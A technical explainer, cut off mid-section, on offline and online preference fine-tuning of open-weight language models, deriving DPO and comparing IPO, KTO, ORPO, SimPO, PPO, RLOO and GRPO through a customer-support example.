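# Offline and online preference optimisation for adapting open-weight language models

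## Preference fine-tuning of open-weight models and the meaning of offline and online

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example answers. Large AI companies run both stages before they release a model. Smaller teams often run them again on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further, to fit it to a product. Offline methods train on a fixed set of answers judged beforehand, while online methods have the model write new answers during training and score them as it produces them. Researchers use "offline" and "online" in more than one sense, so some apparent disagreements between papers are only about terminology.

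### Why imitation leaves a gap

For example, a furniture shop might want a customer-support assistant that gives brief, correct answers. It downloads a model and tests it with a real question about what to do when the tracking page says a parcel was delivered but it isn't there. The model writes five polite paragraphs and gives a refund deadline that differs from the shop's.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Support staff write good replies to a few thousand questions, and training raises the probability of each reply, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the loss as the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the expert's reply and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that reply. A lower loss means that the model's answers resemble the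 experts' more closely.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works well for format and tone, but its data contain no bad answers. Training on a 40-word reply makes that reply more likely, but nothing in the data marks a 200-word version as worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes SFT as pushing the model towards particular text one token at a time, and preference training as comparing whole responses and also showing the model what to avoid.

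Preferences are often easier to collect, too. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. A support supervisor can choose between two drafts in seconds. Comparisons also suit matters with no single right answer, such as how short a reply to an angry customer can be before it sounds rude. But a small program can check some aspects of correctness, such as whether the refund deadline in a reply matches the shop's policy. Researchers call the score from such a check a verifiable reward.

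Zeng and colleagues report that models trained with SFT alone generally do worse than models that go on to preference training, partly because preference training can lead a model to good answers beyond those in the demonstrations. In 2023, however, many developers held that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", and *LIMA* argued that instruction tuning mostly teaches format, which takes only a small set of examples. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples change a model a great deal and raise its scores on some chat benchmarks, but replies that those gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. He also accepts that preference training takes more compute, data and time. If the shop only needs a house style, it should see what SFT alone achieves before adding preference training.

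### Policy, preference pair and reward model

The model being trained is called the policy, written π. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here the action is an answer. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

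A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the missing parcel example, the chosen answer might tell the customer to ask the neighbours and to write back tomorrow for a replacement. The rejected answer is the five-paragraph one with the wrong deadline.

Several thousand such pairs can train a reward model, which gives any single answer a score r. The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings:

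P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the short reply scores 1.5 and the long one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that a judge will choose the short reply 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself.

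In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then trained it to minimise −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over a large mixture of public preference data. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher.

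A single number is a crude summary of a preference. Lambert notes that it has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotators' habits. He also notes that people's preferences drift and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. If the shop's annotators tend to pick longer replies because they look thorough, the reward model will score longer replies higher, which is the opposite of what the shop wanted. Dong and colleagues also trained a model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner without scoring either one. On a standard test of reward models, it reached 94.7% accuracy on reasoning questions, against 86.4% for the Bradley-Terry version, though the two were about level on ordinary chat. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore loses some accuracy, at least where correctness matters, but most methods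 keep it because a score per answer is so convenient to optimise.

### The shared objective

A policy that chased the reward model's score without limit would sooner or later find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before preference training (usually the SFT model), and charge the policy for moving away from it. The common objective is to maximise

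E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the parcel question had only two possible replies, a long one with probability 80% under the reference model and reward 0, and a short one with probability 20% and reward 1. The best policy would write the short reply 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1. For real text, nobody can do the rescaling,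 because it needs a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses algebra to remove the sum and trains directly on the preference pairs, whereas proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) sample answers and reinforce those that score well.

The KL term guards against over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall. Both offline and online training carry this risk. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. On four public datasets, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, in both kinds of training.

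### Who writes, who judges, and when

The words "offline" and "online" conflate three separate facts about a training run: which model wrote the answers, who or what judges them, and when the answers are written and judged.

The answers in a preference dataset may come from the policy itself, an earlier version of it, or an unrelated model. Many public datasets contain no answers from the policy being trained. Lambert describes two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Answers from other sources can be improbable under the policy. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Large gave clearly lower probability to texts by the larger PaLM 2-S than to its own. Data are on-policy when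 the policy being trained generated them. Strictly, even the SFT model's own answers stop being on-policy after the first update, because the policy has changed.

The policy can change a great deal during training. Dong and colleagues cite a run at Anthropic in which the average ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's passed e^25, or about 72 billion. For a 200-token answer, that is only about 13% per token. Still, the trained policy was writing answers that the starting model would hardly ever have produced, and pairs collected at the start are a poor guide to those answers.

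The judge can be a person, a reward model, a program that checks the answer, or another language model with written instructions. A language model's instructions are quick to change. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length of the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, while quality stayed above that of the SFT model. The furniture shop could try the same thing in an afternoon. It could also produce preference pairs for brevity without a judge, using a method Lambert describes for other formatting rules. The shop would sample one reply with the length limit in the prompt and one without, use code to check which reply obeys the limit, and mark that one as chosen.

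Timing causes most of the confusion, because answers and human judgements can arrive at different times. The table sets out some common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Author of the answers | Judge | When the answers appear | When people label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Other models | People or a language model | Before training | Before training, if at all |
| DPO on the team's own samples | The SFT model | People, a reward model or a check | Before training | Before training, if at all |
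| PPO or GRPO with a reward model | The current policy | A fixed reward model | During training | Before training |
| Online DPO in Guo and colleagues | The current policy | A language model with instructions | During training | Never |

In most papers on fine-tuning, "online" means the third or fourth row, where a fixed reward model or some other automatic judge scores fresh answers. It seldom means fresh human labels. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the online and offline runs used the same loss function and started from the same human preference pairs. The offline run trained the policy on those pairs. The online run used them to train a preference model, which then judged the policy's new answers, so it had no additional information from people.

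Other researchers call training "online" only if it collects new preference labels as the policy changes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collect a preference for each of 64 prompts, update the reward model and the policy, and then collect the next batch with the updated policy. Their baseline, which they call "offline RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), gathers all its labels first and fits the reward model once, but its policy still trains on newly generated answers. Guo and colleagues would call that policy training online. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also uses the stricter definition, and so classes most existing RLHF as offline. The claim that online training needs far fewer labels therefore depends on which definition is meant. The experiments by Asghari and colleagues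 used no new human labels, because a large reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the preferences instead.

Live human judgement is rare because it is expensive. Dong and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as projects that improved their models with repeated rounds of new feedback, but consider this unaffordable for most open-source groups. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) trains a model to reply to customers' online reviews, a task close to the furniture shop's. It uses past reviews and pairs built from them because live feedback from users is too expensive. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains that fixed pairs can miss errors that arise only from text the model has begun itself. For example, the shop's assistant might get into the habit of opening with "I've checked your order" and then have to invent a status.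 No pair will correct this habit if no answer in the dataset opens that way.

### A scale from offline to online

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place offline and online training on a scale defined by a number, s. During training, one copy of the model learns while another generates the answers, and the system copies the learner's weights into the generator every s updates. When s = 1, every batch of answers comes from the latest policy, and training is fully online. When s is infinite, the generator keeps its initial weights throughout, and training is offline. Training with any value in between is semi-online.

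Their runs on general chat prompts lasted 1,500 updates. A run of that length needs 1,500 rounds of generation at s = 1 and 150 at s = 10, while offline training needs only one. A larger s also lets the generator process many prompts in parallel without waiting for the learner. Iterative DPO, in which a team trains on a whole dataset, generates new answers and repeats the process, is semi-online training with long rounds. The length of a round depends on the dataset, and one full pass over the 1,000 chat prompts in these experiments took only 32 updates.

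The scale measures how stale the answers are but not who judges them. It also assumes that the policy's starting version wrote the first batch, so DPO on the SFT model's samples and DPO on Qwen's answers both have s = infinity, although the data are very different.

### LoRA, and what a team has to weigh

Whatever the value of s, a team must decide how much of the model to train. Updating all the parameters takes a lot of memory, because the usual optimiser stores two extra numbers for each one. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues presented in 2022, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W plus a scaled product BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank, or inner dimension, of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000,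 less than 1% of that. These matrices form an adapter, which a team can store separately and switch on or off. If the frozen weights already include the SFT stage, switching the adapter off gives back the reference model, so the team doesn't need a second full copy in memory. LoRA works with both offline and online methods.

The shop's first criterion in choosing a method is quality, meaning whether customers get shorter and more accurate answers than the SFT model gave them. Stability matters almost as much to a small team, because a run that collapses on its third day still uses up the budget. Online methods have serving requirements, meaning the hardware and software that generate answers during training, and offline methods avoid most of these once the dataset exists. Data cost covers the prompts and their labels, whether the labels come from people or a paid model. Engineering effort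 is the hardest of the five to estimate. It includes the weeks spent getting the generator, the judge and the learner to work together, and then diagnosing faults such as answers that have become far too short.

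## How offline methods work, from DPO to its variants

Offline training needs only an SFT model and a file of preference pairs. The usual method is DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy's own probabilities can replace a separate reward model, which makes preference training almost as simple as supervised learning. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6*, a lecture on DPO, that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the method appeared in May 2023, and that they needed until the autumn to find data and settings that worked.

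Researchers have since published dozens of DPO variants. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of the loss and found none that reliably beat the original. Four variants are still worth knowing because each addresses a specific difficulty with DPO, and two of them change what a team has to supply.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the shared objective, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit inside one. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the task into minimising

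E[log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) )]

This would itself be a KL divergence if the expression under π were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values over all possible answers don't add up to one. Their sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), summed over every answer y

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so this step only adds a constant to the objective. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled distribution, which is smallest when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore

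π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This formula is older than language models. Zeng and colleagues trace it to models of human choice in which a person maximises a reward minus a penalty for departing from a default behaviour.

Rafailov and colleagues then read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

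The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair. Both rewards contain the same term, β · log Z(x), so the intractable sum Z(x) cancels.

The two-reply parcel example shows the cancellation. With β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of the short reply from 20% to 40.5% and lowered that of the long one from 80% to 59.5%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.70 and −0.30. They differ by 1, which is the difference between the two rewards, and we can calculate this without knowing Z(x).

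All that remains is to put the policy in training where π* stood and to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the DPO loss is

−log sigmoid( β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. This is the loss for training a reward model, with β · log(π / π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They also prove that dropping Z(x) costs nothing in principle: two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy.

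The proof applies to an ideal minimum of the loss, though. A dataset of a few thousand pairs omits almost every possible answer, and the loss doesn't determine how probable the model should make the omitted ones.

### One pair in numbers, and what β does

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has been under way for a while. The chosen reply's log-probability is now 2 above the reference model's, so the policy is about seven times as likely to produce that reply as it was originally. The rejected reply's log-probability is 3 below the reference model's, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was. The gap is 2 − (−3) = 5, and the scaled margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

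At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was −log(0.5) = 0.693. The margin is now 0.5, so the loss is −log sigmoid(0.5) = 0.474. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that a judge picks the chosen reply has risen from 50% to 62%.

The gradient of the loss determines what the next update does to this pair. Rafailov and colleagues write it as

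−β · w · (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)), where w = sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

An update against this gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight w sets the strength of the push. It was 0.5 at the start and is 0.38 now. If the policy had the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.5, w would be 0.62. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on the update.

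The weight matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method without the weight, which simply raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. It would also be 0.474 if the chosen reply's log-probability were 1 below the reference model's and the rejected reply's were 6 below, so the loss can fall while the chosen reply becomes less probable.

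The constant β sets how large a gap the policy needs before a pair has little further effect on training. Predicting the chosen answer with 90% confidence takes a gap of about 22 when β = 0.1, but only 4.4 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Unlike online training, DPO doesn't measure the KL divergence on the policy's own answers during training. Lambert calls the final distance static because the dataset and β together determine it. If the shop finds its model has drifted too far, it has to change the dataset or β and train again.

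### The training loop

A training run repeats the same few steps:

1. Load a batch of pairs (64 in Rafailov and colleagues' default settings).
2. Run the policy over each prompt with its chosen answer and again with its rejected answer, adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. Do the same with the frozen reference model.
4. Work out the gap, multiply it by β and compute the loss.
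5. Update the policy's weights, or only the adapter if the team uses LoRA.

The fourth step takes four lines of code in Lambert's lecture. Every pair needs just four numbers, two from each model.

Neither model generates text at any point. This saves a lot of time, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel but has to write a new answer one token at a time. The reference model's scores never change, so a team can compute them once, save them and remove the model from memory before training begins.

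If the shop drew both drafts of each reply from its SFT model, that model is the natural choice of reference model. A public dataset of other models' answers has no such natural reference. Rafailov and colleagues faced this problem with Anthropic's set of 170,000 dialogues, so they first fine-tuned their base model on the chosen answers alone and used the result as the reference. This made the reference more likely to produce answers like those in the data.

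Pairs can also come from rankings. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and turned every set of four into six pairs. A supervisor who ranks four drafts can therefore supply six pairs, although these overlap and carry less information than pairs from six separate prompts would. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of the loss for whole rankings.

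### IPO and the problem of certain preferences

Suppose 80% of the shop's supervisors would choose the short parcel reply. Only one of them labels the pair, and she chooses it, so the file records a 100% preference for the short reply.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one answer in a pair is always preferred, DPO with enough training pushes the probability of the other towards zero. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 100% only when the difference in reward is infinite, so the DPO loss on the pair keeps falling as the gap widens. A larger β slows this process but does not stop it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model suffers less because its training stops well short of infinite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

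Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

(gap − 1/(2β))²

The gap is the same quantity as in DPO, and its target is 1/(2β) (β is τ in the original paper). With β = 0.1, the target is 5. The parcel pair in the worked example has a gap of 5, so its IPO loss is zero and training doesn't change the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it. If the gap grew to 7, IPO would reduce it towards 5.

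If the reference model gives two answers a 50% probability each and judges always prefer the first, DPO's optimal policy gives the first answer 100% for any β. IPO's optimal policy gives it 62% when β = 1 and 99% when β = 0.1, so in IPO β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small problems with three or four possible answers, without training a language model. They ran 18,000 updates on a handful of preferences, and DPO collapsed onto one answer, as the theory predicts. A real training run usually goes through its preference pairs between one and three times, and stopping early limits the same overfitting, as they acknowledge. IPO's advantage should be greatest when a team trains for many passes on a small dataset.

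*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's fixed target can leave a pair in the wrong order even when the loss is zero. Suppose the short reply is preferred, but the reference model's log-probability for the long reply is 8 higher. If the target is to move the gap by 5 in favour of the short reply, the loss reaches zero with the long reply still 3 ahead, or about 20 times as likely.

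IPO uses the same data and reference model as DPO. Switching between them usually takes a one-line change to the training code, so a team that suspects overfitting can easily try IPO.

### KTO and the thumbs-down button

The shop may not have pairs of replies to compare, because its chat window shows a customer only one reply to each question, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. DPO can't use these ratings unless two replies to the same prompt have opposite labels.

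Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single labelled answers. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Let r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and let z₀ be the reference point. The loss for one example is

- λ_D · (1 − sigmoid(β(r − z₀))) if the answer is desirable
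- λ_U · (1 − sigmoid(β(z₀ − r))) if it is undesirable

The two λ values are weights, normally 1. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, a thumbs-up reply whose log-probability has risen by 2 has a loss of 0.45, and a thumbs-down reply whose log-probability has fallen by 3 has a loss of 0.43. Both losses started at 0.5, and neither calculation requires a second reply to the same prompt.

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, but measuring that would require generating text. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's answer, so a question about a wobbly table might get the reply about the missing parcel. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. If the policy has only made polite customer-service prose more likely everywhere, the mismatched answers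 also become more likely, so z₀ rises and the loss on thumbs-up replies barely improves. To improve it further, the policy has to make each reply more likely specifically for its own question.

Good and bad ratings rarely come in equal numbers. If the shop has 500 thumbs-up and 5,000 thumbs-down replies, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, weighting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs-down. In a test on a Llama model with seven billion parameters, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples, and their method still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

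The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so an example with a very high or very low r has little influence on training. This helps when the label is wrong, as customer ratings often will be, since a customer may give a thumbs-down because the sofa was late and not because the reply was bad. But a correct label on a difficult question can have just as little influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs, and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones. KTO can train on pairs by splitting each one into a desirable and an undesirable example.

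The KTO paper also acknowledges that Kahneman and Tversky fitted their curve to gambles for money, and that people almost certainly judge text differently. The practical argument for KTO is its label format. *MR-Align* (2025) later used that format, building on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

A team that switches from DPO to KTO should also raise its learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a model with eight billion parameters, ten times the usual DPO value. They found that this rate also suited LoRA.

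### ORPO and training in one stage

DPO and IPO normally follow a separate SFT stage and compare the policy with a frozen reference model. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) set out to remove both requirements. They started from a flaw in SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen answers from a preference dataset, the probability of the rejected answers rose too, sometimes above that of the chosen ones. This could plausibly happen with the parcel replies, since the good one and the bad one share most of their vocabulary and tone.

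ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

SFT loss on the chosen answer + λ · (−log sigmoid( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) ))

The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Using the mean keeps P from shrinking just because an answer is long.

If a chosen reply has P = 0.6 and a rejected one has P = 0.4, their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, the odds ratio is 2.25 and the penalty is 0.37. The SFT loss is −log(0.6) = 0.51. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Mistral 7B, which would make the total loss 0.51 + 0.04 = 0.55. Most of the loss comes from imitating the chosen reply, while the penalty steers the model away from the rejected style.

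With ORPO, the shop could therefore start from a base model and train once, on pairs. The chosen answers must then be good enough to imitate, which DPO doesn't require. If a supervisor chooses the less bad of two poor drafts, DPO trains the model to favour it over the other, while ORPO also trains the model to write it.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chat benchmark, Hong and colleagues' best Mistral model had a win rate of 12.2%, against 11.0% for Zephyr β, which other developers made from Mistral with SFT and DPO. The two models were trained on different data, so the loss may not explain the difference. In a more closely matched comparison on Llama 2, the SFT and DPO runs produced output too broken to evaluate. That failure is better evidence of poor settings than of a weakness in DPO.

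### SimPO and the length of answers

The DPO loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Longer answers have more terms in the sum, so their log-ratios vary more, and the policy can learn to exploit length, which is a drawback for anyone who wants shorter replies.

Meng and colleagues introduced simple preference optimisation (SimPO) in 2024. It uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, give its loss as

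−log sigmoid( β · (average for chosen) − β · (average for rejected) − γ )

where γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win.

Suppose the short parcel reply has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −40, while the long one has 200 tokens and a total of −160. The short reply has the higher total only because it has fewer tokens. Its average per token is −1.0, which is lower than the long reply's −0.8. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the sigmoid's input is −2.0 + 1.6 − 1 = −1.4 and the loss is 1.62. If training raises the short reply's average to −0.8 and lowers the long reply's to −1.5, the input becomes 0.4 and the loss drops to 0.51.

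SimPO's β is on a different scale from DPO's because it multiplies an average rather than a sum. Ahrabian and colleagues searched β from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO and from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO. SimPO also has an extra setting to tune, γ, for which they tried values from 0.5 to 1.6.

Without a reference model, the loss doesn't penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Ahrabian and colleagues warn that the policy could diverge sharply and get worse at other tasks. But they found less divergence with SimPO, which has no reference model, than with DPO when they trained Phi-3 Medium, an open-weight Microsoft model, on helpfulness and safety data. At each method's best settings, SimPO's KL divergence from the SFT model was 21% lower than DPO's, and its answers were 23% shorter.

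They also tested a compromise called LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the answer's length and keeps the reference model. Its answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence was 26% lower. LN-DPO looks sensible for the furniture shop to try before giving up the reference model.

### What each method needs

The format of a team's labels often narrows its choice of method before it compares their quality. A team with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down records can use KTO immediately, but must collect second answers and new judgements for the other four methods. The stage counts in the table include SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could be used without SFT on Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, whereas models trained with DPO but no SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

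| Method | Data format | Reference model | Number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs, or rankings | Yes | Two |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Two |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad; pairs after splitting | Yes | Two, or one with a strong base model |
| ORPO | Preference pairs whose chosen answers are worth imitating | No | One |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | Two |

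## How online and semi-online methods work

For online training, the furniture shop would replace its file of preference pairs with a list of real customer questions and an automatic way to score the policy's replies.

Online methods use the same training loop and differ mainly in how they turn scores into updates. PPO trains an extra network for this purpose. GRPO and the closely related RLOO replace that network with an average of the scores, and online DPO applies the offline DPO loss to newly generated pairs of responses.

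### The common loop

Each pass through the loop has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Have the generator, a copy of the policy, write one or more answers to each prompt. These answers are the rollouts.
3. Score every rollout.
4. Use the scores to update the policy.
5. Copy the new weights into the generator and start again.

In semi-online training, the fifth step happens only every s updates. Lanchantin and colleagues built one such pipeline that runs either DPO or GRPO, depending on the loss.

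The rollouts for a prompt have to differ, or there is nothing to compare. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore sampled at a temperature of 1.0, drawing each token according to the policy's own probabilities. Lambert warns that a very low temperature makes the answers nearly identical, while a very high one produces many malformed answers.

Most teams also cap the length of a rollout. A reward model can score replies unpredictably when they are cut off mid-sentence, so Lambert recommends scoring only replies that end on their own and penalising the rest. For the shop, a tight cap would also crudely penalise five-paragraph replies.

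### From scores to updates

The simplest update rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each rollout it moves the weights by an amount proportional to

reward · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient is the direction that makes the answer more probable, and the reward sets how far to move.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the missing parcel question and they score 1, 3, 2 and 6. All four scores are positive, so REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every reply, including the worst. This would still work with very many samples, because probabilities must add up to one, so the replies pushed up most would gain probability at the expense of the others. With only four samples, the update depends heavily on which replies were sampled.

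Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. The baseline is an estimate of how well the policy usually does on that prompt, and the difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the answer, because ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own answers.

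### PPO and its four models

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a general method for reinforcement learning, and early work on RLHF made it the standard choice for language models. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models that a PPO run has to load at once:

- the policy, which training updates
- the reference model, which stays frozen and supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty
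- the reward model, which also stays frozen and scores finished answers
- the critic, or value model, which training updates alongside the policy

The critic supplies the baseline. It is usually another language model of about the policy's size, and after each token it predicts the answer's final reward. Developers often initialise it from the reward model. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

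PPO treats each token as a separate action. Only the last token receives the reward model's score, but every token incurs a KL penalty of β · log(π / π_ref). The critic helps assign credit for the final score to individual tokens by predicting that score as the reply is written. Suppose it predicts 3 just before the policy writes "I've checked your order" and 1 just after, because replies that open this way tend to invent a delivery status. If we treat the phrase as a single token and ignore the KL penalty, its advantage is 1 − 3 = −2. If we instead use the actual final score, and the reply earns 2, the advantage is 2 − 3 = −1.

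The first calculation is inaccurate if the critic's predictions are poor, and the second is noisy because it depends on everything the policy wrote afterwards. PPO normally blends the two using generalised advantage estimation. The setting λ controls the blend, from only the first calculation at λ = 0 to only the second at λ = 1.

Generating text is slow, so PPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

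ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy as it was when it generated the batch. This is different from the reference model, which stays fixed for much longer, often for the whole run. For each token, PPO then maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function confines the ratio to a narrow range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

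Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote it and has 0.25 after two updates, so the ratio is 1.25. If the advantage is +1, the objective takes the smaller of 1.25 and the clipped value, 1.2. Because 1.2 is a constant, its gradient is zero and the token doesn't contribute to the next update. If the advantage is −1, the objective takes the smaller of −1.25 and −1.2, which is −1.25. That term still has a gradient, so PPO keeps lowering the token's probability. Clipping therefore stops an update only when the policy has already moved a long way in the desired direction on the evidence of one batch.

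Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that language models need every part of PPO. In their PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 towards 0, so relying on the critic's predictions in the middle of an answer made training worse. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. They argue that an SFT model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes its updates much less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random weights. Their evidence comes from runs in which the policy stayed close to the model that wrote the answers. Clipping matters more when a system makes many updates per batch or trains on stale rollouts.

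### RLOO and GRPO

If the critic adds little, a team can take the baseline from the rollouts themselves. Ahmadian and colleagues proposed this for language models using REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an estimator from 2019. The policy writes K answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

The update is the average of A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x) over the K answers. RLOO treats the whole answer as one action, so every token in it gets the same advantage. It subtracts the KL penalty from each answer's score before comparing the answers, using R = r − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 3 and whose log-probability has risen by 5 since the SFT stage has R = 2.5.

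DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed the critic in a slightly different way when it introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its researchers wanted to save the memory and computation that a critic takes. They also pointed out that a critic is hard to train when only the last token has a score. GRPO compares each reward with the mean of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

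A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

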